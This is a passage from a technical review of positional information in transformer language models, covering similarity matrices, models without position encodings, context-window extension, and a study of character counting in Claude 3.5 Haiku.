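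Lequeu and colleagues studied ordinary text using a model with a separate position stream. The position vectors of a single document form clusters, one per sentence, which become more distinct in deeper layers. Sentence boundaries fall in different places in different documents, so averaging over many documents would blur these clusters. Some of the smoothness that Song and Zhong found in language models may therefore come from the variety of the texts. The clusters do not seem to harm the model, which scored best or tied for best on 42 of 65 linguistic tests.

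The format also explains the failure on short numbers. When numbers have one to four digits, the plus sign falls at positions 2 to 5, where it never appeared in training. The model could therefore fail on them no matter how smooth its positional averages were.

This explanation is incomplete because the training numbers varied in length. If the first number is equally likely to have any length from five to ten digits, the plus sign has a one-in-six chance of appearing at each position from 6 to 11. Suppose each role has its own vector, and these vectors are equally long and at right angles to each other. The averages at positions 5 and 6, before centring, would then have a similarity of 0.98, which is too high to count as a fracture. If the vector for the plus sign were ten times as long as the vector for a digit, the similarity would fall to 0.45. Hidden states can differ that much in length,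 as they do between the first token of a text and later tokens, but nobody has reported the lengths of this model's hidden states.

The fractured matrix seems more likely to be a result of the training format than the cause of the failure. Retraining the model with a random number of filler characters before each sum would help test this, because a digit's position would be less closely tied to its role. *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* (2025) uses a similar control in its counting tasks, where variants of variable length prevent a transformer from using its position instead of counting. If the addition model's matrix became smooth but the model still failed on short numbers, a lack of smoothness could not be causing the failure. Another check, which needs no retraining, is to average the hidden states by role, such as "third digit of the first number",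 subtract those averages, and see whether the positional averages of what remains are smooth.

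## Transformers without position encodings: nearby tokens resemble each other

The language models described so far receive position explicitly, through a table of vectors, a formula, a rotation or a penalty on distant tokens. Some transformers, called NoPE models (for "no position encodings"), have none of these. Their similarity matrices still have a band along the diagonal, even before training.

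### Word order without position vectors

Attention scores alone ignore word order (see the section on GPT-2). In terms of formal languages, *The Role of Logic and Automata in Understanding Transformers* (2025) states that a model without position encodings or a mask accepts a string only if it also accepts every reordering of that string.

The causal mask hides later tokens, which makes order matter, but only from the second layer on. In the texts "dog bites man." and "man bites dog.", the full stop is the fourth token. In layer 1, it attends to the same four tokens in both texts, so its output is the same. The output for "dog" differs, because "dog" attends only to itself in the first text and to all three words in the second. In layer 2, the full stop attends to these outputs, so its own output can differ between the texts.

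In *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information*, Haviv, Ram and colleagues (2022) tested how much worse a model performs without position encodings. They trained next-token models with 1.3 billion parameters, as well as models that fill in masked words and have no causal mask. The table gives their perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the correct token (lower is better).

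| Position encoding | Next-token models | Masked-word models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.10 | 147.18 |
| Learned table | 13.05 | 4.06 |
| Fixed sines and cosines | 12.93 | 4.07 |
| Penalty on distant tokens (ALiBi) | 12.51 | 4.00 |

Removing the position encodings barely affected the next-token models but severely damaged the masked-word models. In the next-token NoPE model, probes detected no position information at the input but clear signs of it within four layers. By the middle layer, they detected about as much as in the model with a learned position table. Shuffling the tokens before a randomly chosen one raised the loss on that token from about 4 to about 11, so the model does use order. But part of the increase probably comes from scrambled text being unfamiliar to the model, since a loss of 11 is about what uniform guessing among 50,000 tokens would give, and a model that merely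 ignored order would do better.

Haviv and colleagues conjectured that the mask lets a model infer how many tokens precede the current one. This fails when all the tokens are identical. Gelberg, Eguchi and colleagues (2025) prove in *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings* that a NoPE model then produces the same output at every position, because averaging identical vectors gives the same vector however many there are. A special marker at the start of the text solves the problem, because a head that attends equally to all i available tokens gives the marker a weight of 1/i, from which later layers could recover i.

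### What averaging does to length and angle

Two proposals for where the position information sits both follow from one simple model. Suppose the token vectors e₁, e₂, e₃ and so on have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, and that a head gives equal weight to every token it can attend to. Its output at position i is then the running average

uᵢ = (e₁ + e₂ + … + eᵢ)/i.

The squared length of uᵢ is i × 1/i² = 1/i, so later outputs are shorter. For a position i before j, the two averages have i tokens in common, and each contributes 1/(ij) to the inner product, which is therefore 1/j. Dividing by both lengths gives the cosine similarity:

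(1/j) / √(1/(ij)) = √(i/j).

| | 4 | 5 | 6 | 20 | 21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.45 | 0.44 |
| 5 | 0.89 | 1 | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| 6 | 0.82 | 0.91 | 1 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| 20 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 1 | 0.98 |
| 21 | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.98 | 1 |

Similarity falls with distance from the diagonal, which Zuo and colleagues call the adjacency pattern. The similarity depends on the ratio of the two positions instead of their difference, so the matrix is not Toeplitz. For example, positions 4 and 5 have similarity 0.89, and positions 20 and 21 have 0.98. The band of high similarity therefore widens towards the bottom right. Similarity drops below 0.9 after 5 steps from position 20 and after 235 steps from position 1,000.

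Chi, Fan and colleagues (2023) proposed in *Latent Positional Information is in the Self-Attention Variance of Transformer Language Models* that the model gets position from the shrinking length, which they measure as the variance of a vector's coordinates. They analysed an untrained network with 768-number vectors and random weights with a standard deviation of 0.02. With these settings, attention scores differ so little that a token whose score is one standard deviation above another's gets only about 9% more weight, so attention is close to the equal averaging assumed above. The variance of each coordinate of the attention output at position m is then about 0.094/m.

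Chi and colleagues also fed random vectors to a frozen, untrained network and trained a probe to predict each vector's position. The probe did better than always guessing the middle of the sequence, and it improved further when the network had more layers. In a model trained on web text, the variance in the lowest layer still fell with position much as predicted, but higher layers departed from the prediction.

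Some information about position survives layer normalisation, even though normalisation gives all hidden states a standard length. Each hidden state is the sum of the token's own vector and the attention output, and only the attention output shrinks at later positions. Rescaling the sum doesn't change the proportions of the two parts. With the settings above, the token's own vector makes up 0.4% of the squared length at position 1 and half of it at position 236. Chi and colleagues show that the variance of individual coordinates therefore still depends on position after normalisation.

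The second proposal, from Zuo and colleagues in 2025, is that position information lies in the angles between vectors, which rescaling does not affect. Their derivation allows unequal attention weights. Because the weights at each position sum to one, each additional token tends to leave less weight for the earlier ones, so the inner product with an earlier output tends to fall. This holds on average but not for every set of weights.

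The token's own vector also affects the heatmap. Adding it to the attention output, again with Chi and colleagues' settings, lowers the similarity of positions 20 and 21 from 0.98 to 0.90, and that of positions 1,000 and 1,001 from 0.9995 to 0.19. In a long text, a heatmap of attention outputs from the first layer could therefore show a band that widens at later positions, while a heatmap of the hidden states after that layer shows one that fades.

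### The band in small models

Zuo and colleagues looked for the band in NanoGPT, a small open version of GPT, with six layers and 10.6 million parameters. They removed its position encodings and trained it on four tasks that require order:

- Addition: given "123+456=", write the sum with its digits in reverse order.
- Reversal: given "rev(1234)=", write 4321.
- Indexing: given "wherex(134504392,4)=", write 2, the place of the first 4, counting from zero.
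- Ordering: given "order(67812,28716)=", write 42130, the original place of each digit in the second number.

The adjacency probability score measures how consistently nearby tokens resemble each other, which avoids judging heatmaps by eye. Each row of the similarity matrix is scored using the cells up to and including the diagonal. The row's score is the share of all pairs of these cells in which the cell closer to the diagonal has the higher value, and the matrix's score is the average over rows. For example, a row with the values 0.3, 0.6, 0.5 and 1 has six pairs. Only 0.6 and 0.5 are in the wrong order, so the row scores 5/6, or about 0.83. A random matrix scores about 0.5.

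| Task (usual input length) | Token vectors, untrained | Token vectors, trained | Layers 1–6, untrained | Layers 1–6, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition (9) | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.99–1.00 | 0.85–0.99 |
| Reversal (22) | 0.49 | 0.58 | 0.97–0.99 | 0.82–0.99 |
| Indexing (20) | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.98–0.99 | 0.79–0.96 |
| Ordering (18) | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.98–1.00 | 0.76–0.98 |

The token vectors have no band because they have not yet passed through attention. One layer of attention is enough to produce it. In the trained models, the average score peaks at about 0.98 in layers 2 and 3, then falls to 0.82 in layer 6. Models with 12 or 24 layers, and with narrower or wider hidden states, gave similar results.

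Some initial weights remove the pattern, but they are far from those used in normal practice. Raising the weights' standard deviation from 0.02 to 0.2 lowered the untrained network's scores to between 0.55 and 0.73. Chi and colleagues' analysis suggests why. The spread of the attention scores grows with the square of the weights' standard deviation, so it becomes 100 times as large. Each head then gives most of its attention to a few tokens, and neighbouring outputs no longer average nearly the same set. Changing the mean of the weights mattered less. With a mean of 8, the band survived in layer 1 but disappeared from the later layers. The paper's text states that a mean of 4 already removes it, but the reported scores at that mean are all 0.95 or higher.

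As a control, Zuo and colleagues trained a model on the indexing task with unmasked attention and a learned vector for each position. Its similarity matrices looked random before and after training, so the mask is necessary for this kind of band. The control also shows that a model can have access to position without a band.

The score depends only on the order of the cells, not on how much they differ. The formula √(i/j) scores a perfect 1 for a text of any length, even though it gives positions 990 and 1,000 a similarity of 0.995, which would make them indistinguishable in most heatmaps. All of these inputs were short, so the scores don't show whether the pattern would remain usable in a long document.

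### Length compared with angle

Zuo and colleagues applied the same score to the variance of the hidden states, to check whether it changes steadily with position. In untrained networks it did, with scores of 0.90 to 0.99 after the first layer. Training disturbed this order more than it disturbed the similarities, as the scores for the last layer show:

| Task | Similarity, layer 6 | Variance, layer 6 |
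|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.85 | 0.51 |
| Reversal | 0.83 | 0.63 |
| Indexing | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Ordering | 0.76 | 0.43 |

They then trained probes to predict a token's position in inputs of 32 tokens. Each probe received the full output vector, its variance, or its cosine similarity to the vector at the last position. They trained the probes on strings of the digits 5 to 9 and tested them on strings of 0 to 4, so memorising particular digits could not help. Cosine similarity gave the best predictions in almost every layer of both untrained and trained models. In trained models, variance did worse than the full vector from layer 2 onwards.

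This comparison favours cosine similarity in one respect, because the last position is always number 32 and so gives the probe a fixed reference point. Under the simple model, the probe could recover i from √(i/32). A token in the middle of the string has no such reference, because the mask prevents it from attending to the last token. The model can compare the last token's vector with the earlier ones only at the last position, so the result is most relevant to what the model can do there.

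The probe's results for full vectors are also hard to interpret. It did poorly on untrained networks, although the variance is a function of the vector and a good enough probe could have computed it. Chi and colleagues had succeeded with an untrained network, but they trained their probe on fresh random vectors, whereas this one was trained on only five digits. It may have learned features of those digits that did not help with the other five.

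Zuo and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence comes from particular architectures and synthetic datasets, and that other data might not show the pattern. They also say that neither variance nor similarity is likely to explain fully how the models solve these tasks, because the probes could not recover position perfectly from either.

### Available to the model, but not necessarily used

The untrained networks cannot reverse even a short number, yet they have higher adjacency scores than the trained networks that can. A narrow model that solved only 56% of the reversal problems also had the band, with scores from 0.73 to 0.96. The heatmap therefore shows that position is available in the hidden states, but not that the model uses it.

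Zuo and colleagues interpret the decline in later layers as a sign that the trained model relies on position early and then discards it to make room for other information. This is plausible, since Haviv and colleagues also found that position becomes harder to read near the output, even in models with encodings. But the decline would also occur if the heads learned to attend to particular digits, because any departure from equal averaging weakens the pattern. Distinguishing these explanations would require an intervention, which the paper does not include.

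Other position effects also exist before training. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (Chowdhury, 2026) models causal attention as repeated averaging over all preceding tokens. In this model, the beginning and end of a text have more influence than the middle. Similarly, trained language models are known to retrieve information less reliably from the middle of a text.

The band in an untrained network is also a relative signal, not a fixed code for each position. Like any band produced by averaging, it would disappear from a cross-similarity matrix between two unrelated texts. Haviv and colleagues' probe recovered absolute positions across many documents, which suggests that training adds a more stable signal. One place to look for it is in the positional averages of NoPE models, discussed in the next section.

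### Whether attention heads can read the pattern

To use the similarity of neighbours, a head has to turn it into attention scores. In the running-average model, the inner product of uᵢ and uⱼ is 1/j for every i before j, so a head that compared the raw vectors would score all earlier tokens equally. If the vectors are first normalised to length 1, the inner product is √(i/j), so more recent tokens score higher.

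This fits the conclusion of *LayerNorm Induces Recency Bias in Transformer Decoders* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026). Earlier theory had predicted that stacked causal attention favours the first tokens of a text, whereas Zuo and colleagues' results suggested that it favours recent ones. Kim and colleagues attribute the difference to layer normalisation. According to *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (2026), Kim and colleagues' result applies to attention scores in the second layer and also holds when modules add their outputs to the residual stream.

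Real heads multiply the vectors by learned query and key matrices before comparing them. Dawes, Alonso and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Local Mixing Encodes Relative Position in Global NoPE Attention* that two independent random matrices produce no preference for recent tokens on average, however strong the band in the hidden states. An untrained network therefore has the band, but its heads can't use it until training aligns the matrices. In the paper's 350-million-parameter models, attention scores hardly depended on distance at initialisation, but a clear preference for recent tokens emerged early in training.

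Models without position encodings seem to take time to learn to use the resemblance between nearby tokens. Gelberg and colleagues found that a NoPE model's loss stayed above a RoPE model's throughout training on 16 billion tokens. At initialisation, the training signal that pushes heads towards attending to the current or preceding token was also much weaker without RoPE.

The causal mask may also provide only limited information about position. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) describes models trained on data that favoured certain positions. Models with position encodings learned a preference for either end of the sequence, but a NoPE model with a causal mask learned only a preference for the beginning. The running average is consistent with this because it separates early positions best. Positions 1 and 2 have a similarity of 0.71, while positions 1,000 and 1,001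 have a similarity of 0.9995.

### Longer texts and causal tests

Dawes and colleagues tested the same averaging on texts of 8,192 tokens. In untrained networks, the attention outputs of ordinary NoPE layers became so alike at later positions that most distances were impossible to tell apart. Sliding-window layers, in which each token attends only to the last w tokens, avoid this. Equal averaging over the window gives tokens d steps apart a similarity of 1 - d/w, or zero once their windows no longer overlap. The head that averaged the last three tokens, in the section on heatmap patterns, was the case w = 3. Beyond the first window, similarity depends only on d, so the band in the matrix is Toeplitz and does not widen. With a window of 128, for example, tokens ten steps apart have similarity 0.92 throughout the rest of the text.

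Recent models combine the two kinds of layer. Kimi K3, a large language model released in 2026, alternates NoPE attention over the whole text with a different local mechanism, in which the contribution of older tokens decays step by step. Dawes and colleagues trained smaller models of this kind, as well as models with sliding windows. In the windowed models, training strengthened the band, the opposite of what Zuo and colleagues found. However, the two studies used different measures. Dawes and colleagues subtracted the similarity between tokens 4,096 positions apart from the similarity between neighbours, so their measure reflects the strength of the band as well as the order of the cells. The band also appeared when the input was random tokens, so related meanings between neighbouring words can't fully explain it.

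Some evidence suggests that models depend on the band. Smaller windows produced stronger bands and lower loss, even though they require less computation. When the window layers also lacked RoPE, models with large windows failed to learn language properly, and their attention scores showed no consistent preference for recent tokens. But changing the window also changes which tokens each layer can combine, and Dawes and colleagues say they cannot fully isolate the band's causal role.

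Ruscio and colleagues removed the mask from every layer of trained Llama, Qwen and Mistral models. Their measure of absolute position in attention fell to between 9% and 35% of its original value. However, these models use RoPE, and removing the mask changes much more than the similarity of neighbouring tokens.

A more direct test would keep the mask but remove the component that each token's hidden state shares with its neighbours in a trained NoPE model, then check whether the model can still reverse a number. Because that component also carries information about which digits came before, the test would need a control task that depends on the digits but not on their order, such as finding the largest one. If the model could no longer reverse numbers but could still find the largest digit, that would be good evidence that it uses the similarity between nearby tokens.

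## Inputs longer than the context window

A model's context window is the longest text it can handle, usually the length of its training texts. On longer inputs, predictions often collapse, both in models with position encodings and in NoPE models, which have none. The usual explanation for models with encodings is that the encodings take values that never occurred in training, which can't explain the collapse in NoPE models. Dong, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Context Window of Large Language Models via Decomposed Positional Vectors*, looked for a common cause in the positional averages.

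Dong and colleagues started from TinyLlama, an open model with 1.1 billion parameters and 22 layers, and trained six versions of it on 50 billion more tokens with a context window of 2,048 tokens. In three versions, each token could attend to all preceding tokens. One of these used RoPE, one used ALiBi, and one had no position encoding. The other three versions used windowed attention. Two had no position encoding, with windows of 512 and 80 tokens, and the third combined RoPE with a window of 512. They then averaged the hidden states at each position over 32,000 texts, as Song and Zhong had done, but compared most of the averages without centring them.

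### How position spreads from the first tokens

After the first layer, only about the first four positions had distinct averages, and the rest were nearly identical. By layer 7, the averages were spread evenly over all positions. In the NoPE model with a 512-token window, Dong and colleagues compared each average with one from a position too late in the text to be influenced by its start. They counted an average as distinct if the similarity was below 0.99. Each layer after the first added about 512 distinct positions, because information can travel at most one window per layer.

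Early positions stand out after one layer because heads give some tokens more weight regardless of the query. Suppose each token carries a standard normal random number, which a head uses as both the token's score and the content it passes on. The first token can attend only to itself, so its average output over many texts is 0. At the second position, the head gives more weight to the larger of two numbers, which raises the average to 0.36. By position 100 the average is above 0.95, and it cannot exceed 1, so later positions hardly differ.

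To test where later positions get their positional signal, Dong and colleagues removed parts of the values, the vectors that attention heads pass on from each token. They compared the new positional averages after position 256 with the original ones. The intact models had perplexities of 7.56 (NoPE) and 6.06 (RoPE).

| Model | Part removed | Similarity (tokens 1–4) | Perplexity (tokens 1–4) | Similarity (tokens 4–256) | Perplexity (tokens 4–256) |
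|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NoPE | whole value | -0.16 | over 1,000 | 0.98 | 8.97 |
| NoPE | centred positional average | -0.18 | over 1,000 | 0.90 | 10.23 |
| NoPE | text-dependent part | 1.00 | 8.20 | 0.95 | 10.55 |
| RoPE | whole value | 0.84 | 11.98 | 0.99 | 6.44 |
| RoPE | centred positional average | 0.17 | over 1,000 | 0.99 | 6.11 |

In the NoPE model, the first four tokens clearly anchor the positions of all the others. The RoPE result is harder to interpret, because removing the whole value did far less damage than removing part of it. This is probably because many heads give the first token much of their attention. If its value is zero, these heads add little, but if only the centred part is missing, they add the overall mean vector to every later token. The collapse may therefore come from this unfamiliar addition rather than from lost position information. Removing the whole values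 of the first tokens also did limited damage in larger RoPE models, raising perplexity from 6.74 to 16.27 in Llama-3-8B and from 7.08 to 8.03 in Yi-9B.

The anchor may also be a particular token rather than a position. When Ruscio and colleagues moved the start-of-text marker from the first position to the ninth in a Llama and a Mistral model, the heavy attention moved with it. A positional average can't separate the token's effect from the position's when the marker always comes first, because the average for that position then includes the marker's content.

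### Beyond the trained length

Dong and colleagues next gave the six models texts of 8,192 tokens. For each position after 2,048, they looked for the most similar average inside the window.

| Position encoding | Attention | Perplexity up to 8,192 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | full | rises sharply |
| RoPE | full | rises sharply |
| ALiBi | full | rises sharply |
| None | window of 512 | rises sharply |
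| None | window of 80 | stable |
| RoPE | window of 512 | stable |

The averages beyond the context window closely resembled those inside it only in the two stable models. For the NoPE model with an attention window of 80, this follows from its design. Information from the start of the text can travel at most 22 × 80 = 1,760 positions through the model's 22 layers, so all later positions share one average, which already occurred in training. With an attention window of 512, the limit is 11,264 positions, and positions after 2,048 have averages that did not occur in training.

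This argument does not explain why the RoPE model, which also had a window of 512, was stable. That stability may not be general. *Periodic and Harmonic Periodic RoPE for Length Extrapolation in LLMs* (2026) compares several encodings for windowed layers and reports that ordinary RoPE was unstable beyond the training length.

Larger models and a NoPE model trained from scratch showed the same pattern at twice their context window:

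| Model | Context window | Perplexity at the window | Perplexity at twice the window | Similarity to averages inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 8,192 | 6.74 | over 1,000 | 0.30 |
| Yi-9B | 4,096 | 7.08 | 102.58 | 0.24 |
| NoPE from scratch | 2,048 | 11.75 | 351.49 | 0.71 |

Similarity does not predict how severe the failure is. The NoPE model kept the highest similarity, yet its perplexity rose about 30-fold, compared with 14-fold for Yi-9B. The unfamiliar averages could also be a symptom of the failure rather than its cause. *Jet-Long* (2026) attributes the failure of RoPE models to rotation angles they never encountered in training and to attention spreading over too many tokens. Either problem could change the positional averages and, independently, damage the predictions.

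### Interpolation seen as a ridge

Several methods extend the context window without further training. One, dynamic NTK, slows RoPE's rotations as the text gets longer. Another, for NoPE models, multiplies all attention scores by a factor λ slightly above 1, which concentrates attention on the highest-scoring tokens.

Dong and colleagues compared the positional averages before and after such an extension in a cross-similarity matrix, with the original positions as rows and the positions after extension as columns. If the model keeps its old averages, the matrix has a ridge on the diagonal. If the model stretches them to twice the length, the ridge advances two columns per row, so token 4,000 has roughly the average that token 2,000 had before. Such a model is interpolating, which means it fits more positions into the range it already used.

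The interpolation ratio comes from one point on the ridge. It is the last extended position whose best match is original position 2,048, divided by 2,048. For a straight ridge that starts in the corner, the ratio equals the number of columns per row.

| Model and method | Target length | Ratio | Similarity of best matches | Perplexity (change) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoPE, dynamic NTK | 4,096 | 2.05 | 0.99 | 6.00 (-0.02) |
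| RoPE, dynamic NTK | 8,192 | 3.75 | 0.96 | 6.78 (+0.76) |
| NoPE, λ = 1.2 | 4,096 | 2.56 | 0.98 | 8.95 (+1.42) |
| NoPE, λ = 1.3 | 8,192 | 4.30 | 0.94 | 17.87 (+10.34) |

A ratio of 2.56 is larger than a twofold extension requires. If the ridge is straight, token 4,096 corresponds only to the average for original position 1,600, so the model leaves over a fifth of its trained range unused. A ratio of 3.75 is slightly too small for a fourfold extension, so the last 512 of the 8,192 tokens fall outside the trained range. The similarities are less informative than the ratios because the averages are uncentred.

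It may seem odd that multiplying attention scores should stretch positions, but a simple model explains it. Suppose a head gives the first token a score of s and every other token a score of 0. At position i, the first token then receives the weight

eˢ / (eˢ + i - 1),

which falls steadily and so carries position, like the start marker's weight of 1/i in the previous section. Multiplying the scores by λ replaces eˢ with e^(λs). Position i′ in the scaled model has the same weight as position i in the original when

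(i′ - 1) / (i - 1) = e^((λ - 1)s).

The right-hand side doesn't depend on i, so all positions stretch by the same factor and the ridge is straight. The measured ratio of 2.56 for λ = 1.2 implies s = 4.7. For λ = 1.3, the formula then predicts a ratio of 4.10, close to the measured 4.30. When Dong and colleagues scaled only the scores between the first tokens and the rest, with λ = 1.2, the ratio was 2.38. This also suggests that most of the stretching comes from later tokens' attention to the first ones.

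### Replacing the averages

The best evidence that unfamiliar averages cause the failure comes from an intervention on the NoPE model. At layer 4, Dong and colleagues replaced the positional average in every hidden state after the fourth token with an average interpolated from the trained range and multiplied by a constant slightly above 1. They left the text-dependent part unchanged. The table gives perplexity on books, with attention scaling for comparison.

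| Change to the NoPE model | 2,048 tokens | 4,096 tokens | 8,192 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.92 | over 1,000 | over 1,000 |
| Averages stretched by 2 | 13.54 | 15.58 | – |
| Averages stretched by 5 | 28.15 | 47.65 | 73.79 |
| Attention scores × 1.2 | 17.03 | 17.05 | over 1,000 |
| Attention scores × 1.3 | 32.07 | 43.84 | 46.59 |

Changing only the positional part at a single layer prevented the collapse at 4,096 tokens, which would be hard to explain if the unfamiliar averages were only a symptom of the collapse. In the NoPE model trained from scratch, the same method lowered perplexity at 4,096 tokens from 110.7 to 29.5.

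At 8,192 tokens the results are much weaker. Dong and colleagues stretched the averages by 5 for a fourfold extension because the effective ratio shrinks in later layers, and even then perplexity was far above its normal level. They chose the layer and the constants by testing which worked best. Perplexity depends heavily on nearby words, so a value of 15.58 doesn't show that the model can use information from 4,000 tokens back. They applied the method only to NoPE models, so for RoPE models the link between unfamiliar averages and failure remains a correlation.

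For the NoPE model with a 512-token window, doubling the window and multiplying the scores by 1.1 reduced perplexity at 4,096 tokens from 713.51 to 14.10. This fits the finding that positional information spreads by one window per layer, since doubling the window doubles how far it spreads.

### One text compared with the average of many

Zuo and colleagues, discussed in the previous section, found that neighbouring tokens resemble each other after one layer of causal attention. At the same depth, Dong and colleagues found almost no difference between positional averages after the first four positions. Both results can be true, because the first comes from single texts and the second from averages over many texts.

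Neighbouring tokens share earlier words, but those words differ from text to text, so averaging across texts removes their effect. In the extreme case, where a head gives equal weight to all available tokens, Dong and colleagues prove that its average output is the same at every position.

Suppose, for example, that each token vector is the sum of a part of length 0.5 shared by all tokens and a part of length 1 unique to that token. All these parts are at right angles to one another, and an attention head averages all available tokens equally.

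| Positions | One text | Average of 32,000 texts | Same average, common part removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 5 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| 4 and 6 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.82 |
| 4 and 20 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.45 |

The band disappears from the uncentred averages but returns when we remove the common part. Averaging makes the vectors of leftover word content about 180 times shorter, but cosine similarity ignores vector length, and the leftover content at neighbouring positions still comes from overlapping sets of tokens. A position signal would normally outweigh this content. Without one, a centred heatmap could show a convincing band however many texts were averaged. Splitting the texts into two halves and plotting the cross-similarity between their averages would reveal that the band came from word content, as it does for two unrelated texts.

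This way of reconciling the two studies is an interpretation. Neither study computed both kinds of matrix, and Zuo and colleagues used strings of digits and much smaller models. Computing both matrices for the same layer of one NoPE model would show whether the interpretation is correct.

### Current long-context models

One can also hold content fixed instead of averaging it away. In *Short Data, Long Context*, Huber, Chang and colleagues (2026) repeated one block of 2,048 tokens 64 times to fill 131,072 positions and gave this text to Llama-4 Scout, a Meta model that mixes RoPE and NoPE layers. They compared the last content token of the first block with the same token in each later block. The similarity fell from layer to layer but did not fall steadily with distance.

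Huber and colleagues attribute the differences to RoPE but call their evidence correlational. RoPE alone does not fully explain the differences, because the distances between tokens are the same inside every block. If the blocks could not attend to each other, their hidden states should have been identical under RoPE, apart from rounding errors. If later blocks could attend to earlier ones, they also had more preceding text, which changes hidden states even in a NoPE model.

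Further training on long texts seems to preserve much of the original positional code. *LongReD* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared hidden states at the same position in original and extended versions of Llama-3-8B, using texts of 8,192 tokens. Changing RoPE's settings for a window of 128,000 tokens lowered the similarity to 0.83, and further training raised it to 0.94. But this comparison uses only the diagonal of the cross-similarity matrix, so it would miss a ridge that had moved off the diagonal. Word content also dominates the hidden states of Llama models, so the scores may reflect position only weakly.

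*RoPE at the End of Its Rope?* (Wu, Du and Peng, 2026) explains long-context failures using attention scores rather than hidden states. RoPE's fast rotations help a head distinguish neighbouring positions, but they can also reverse which of two tokens gets the higher score when only the distance changes. Under certain conditions, beyond some length, no balance between fast and slow rotations lets a head distinguish neighbouring positions without such reversals. Rescaling the fast components improved accuracy on some tasks by up to 20 percentage points in Qwen3-8B and 25 in Llama-3.1-8B, without retraining. These gains show that some long-context errors have a more direct remedy, but they don't refute the account based on positional averages.

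Gelberg and colleagues removed the position encodings from trained models, retrained them briefly at the original length, and report that the models then handled longer texts without any training on them. The NoPE version of TinyLlama also began as a RoPE model, but its performance collapsed at twice its context window. Its 50 billion tokens of further training may have taught it to rely more heavily on its positional averages. If so, on long texts the averages in Gelberg and colleagues' models should either stay within the range seen in training or affect the predictions less.

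## Counting characters in a line: Claude 3.5 Haiku

Each row of the similarity matrix corresponds to a number of characters since the last line break, which the text never states and the model has to compute. In October 2025, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published a study of this count in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from 2024. An archival version followed in January 2026. The study traces the count from the attention heads that compute it to the prediction that depends on it, and tests several of these steps by intervention.

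### The task

Emails, source code and court rulings often have a fixed maximum line width. To continue such a text, a model has to predict a newline token whenever the next word would not fit. The main example is a passage with lines of at most 50 characters. Its last line so far, "element with atomic number 13, also called", has 42 characters, which leaves room for eight. The next word, "aluminum", needs ten with the space before it and the full stop after it, so the correct next token is a newline. If the atomic number is 50 instead, the next word is "tin", which fits.

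The model receives each token as a number that doesn't indicate how many characters the token contains, and the passage doesn't state the line width. The model has to count the characters in the current line, infer the width from earlier lines, subtract the count from the width and compare the result with the length of the next word.

Gurnee and colleagues removed all newlines from a collection of prose and inserted new ones between words, at line widths from 15 to 150 characters in steps of 5. At every width, Haiku predicted the newlines with high probability by the third line.

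### Three matrices with the same pattern

The first matrix compares average hidden states. Gurnee and colleagues grouped tokens by the number of characters since the last newline, from 1 to 150, and averaged the layer-2 hidden states in each group. Positional averages are computed the same way, except that tokens are grouped by the number of tokens since the start of the text. A count of 42 characters can occur on any line and after many different words, so most other content averages out, but the number of tokens since the newline does not because it rises with the character count.

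The second matrix compares the weight vectors of a probe, a classifier that chooses among 150 possible counts. Each count has one weight vector, which forms a row. The classifier's typical error was five characters, so the model's count is approximate.

The third matrix compares the decoder vectors of ten features from a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that covers several layers at once. A feature's decoder vector is the direction it adds when the crosscoder reconstructs a hidden state. The crosscoder had learned ten million features without any labels for character counts, and the activations of these ten rose and fell smoothly with the count. One was active from about 35 to 55 characters, for example, and another from about 45 to 65. For most counts, two of the features were active, and the ranges widened as the count grew.

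All three matrices have a bright diagonal band with ringing on both sides. One set of vectors comes from plain averaging, one from training with labels and one from training without labels, so the ringing is unlikely to be a by-product of one method. Centring would not explain it either, because it lowers the similarity outside the band roughly evenly and would not make it rise again farther from the diagonal.

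Gurnee and colleagues also trained probes after each of the first four layers. The band narrowed from layer to layer, and the side stripes became stronger.

### A curve in six dimensions

The first six principal components capture 95% of the variance of the 150 averages. In the first three, the averages form a curve that resembles a helix, and in the next three they form a more complicated twist. The ten features cover overlapping parts of this curve. When Gurnee and colleagues rebuilt the averages from these features alone, the result followed the original curve closely, with slight kinks near the feature directions.

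A linear probe after layer 1 predicts the count with an R² of 0.985, but this doesn't show that the model stores the count along a straight line. The probe needs only one direction in which the count rises steadily, and a curve can have such a direction while bending in others. On a perfect helix, for example, the coordinate along the axis gives an R² of 1. The heatmap has a band with side stripes, whereas points on a straight line through the origin would produce a uniform matrix, or two solid blocks after centring.

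If the character counts were evenly spaced points on a straight line from the origin, the vector for 150 would also be 150 times as long as the vector for 1. Layer normalisation would then make large counts hard to tell apart. The same problem may explain GPT-2's helix.

Attention heads in the first two layers build the curve together. Each attends to the previous newline by default. For about the first four tokens of a line, one first-layer head attends only to the newline and adds the directions for counts of 5 to 20. Later in the line, it spreads its attention over the preceding tokens and adds the direction for a count of about 40, adjusted down if those tokens are short and up if they are long. Other heads do the same over different ranges. The output of each first-layer head lies almost on a straight line, but their sum is clearly curved. The five main heads in the first layer predict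 the count with an R² of 0.93, and eleven heads across the first two layers reach 0.97.

### In what sense the ripples are optimal

Gurnee and colleagues describe the rippled curve as optimal and support this with the two constructions from the section on heatmap patterns: a circle of 150 points reduced to five dimensions, and a simulation of 100 points on a sphere in six dimensions. "Optimal" has a different meaning in each construction.

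For the circle, the target matrix is a clean band, and the vectors from the five leading eigenvectors give the smallest total squared difference from it that is possible in five dimensions. If the band is narrow, the frequencies kept in those dimensions have nearly equal weight. The similarity then reaches zero at 30 steps, falls to about -0.25 at 44 steps and rises to 0.2 at 75 steps, on the opposite side of the circle.

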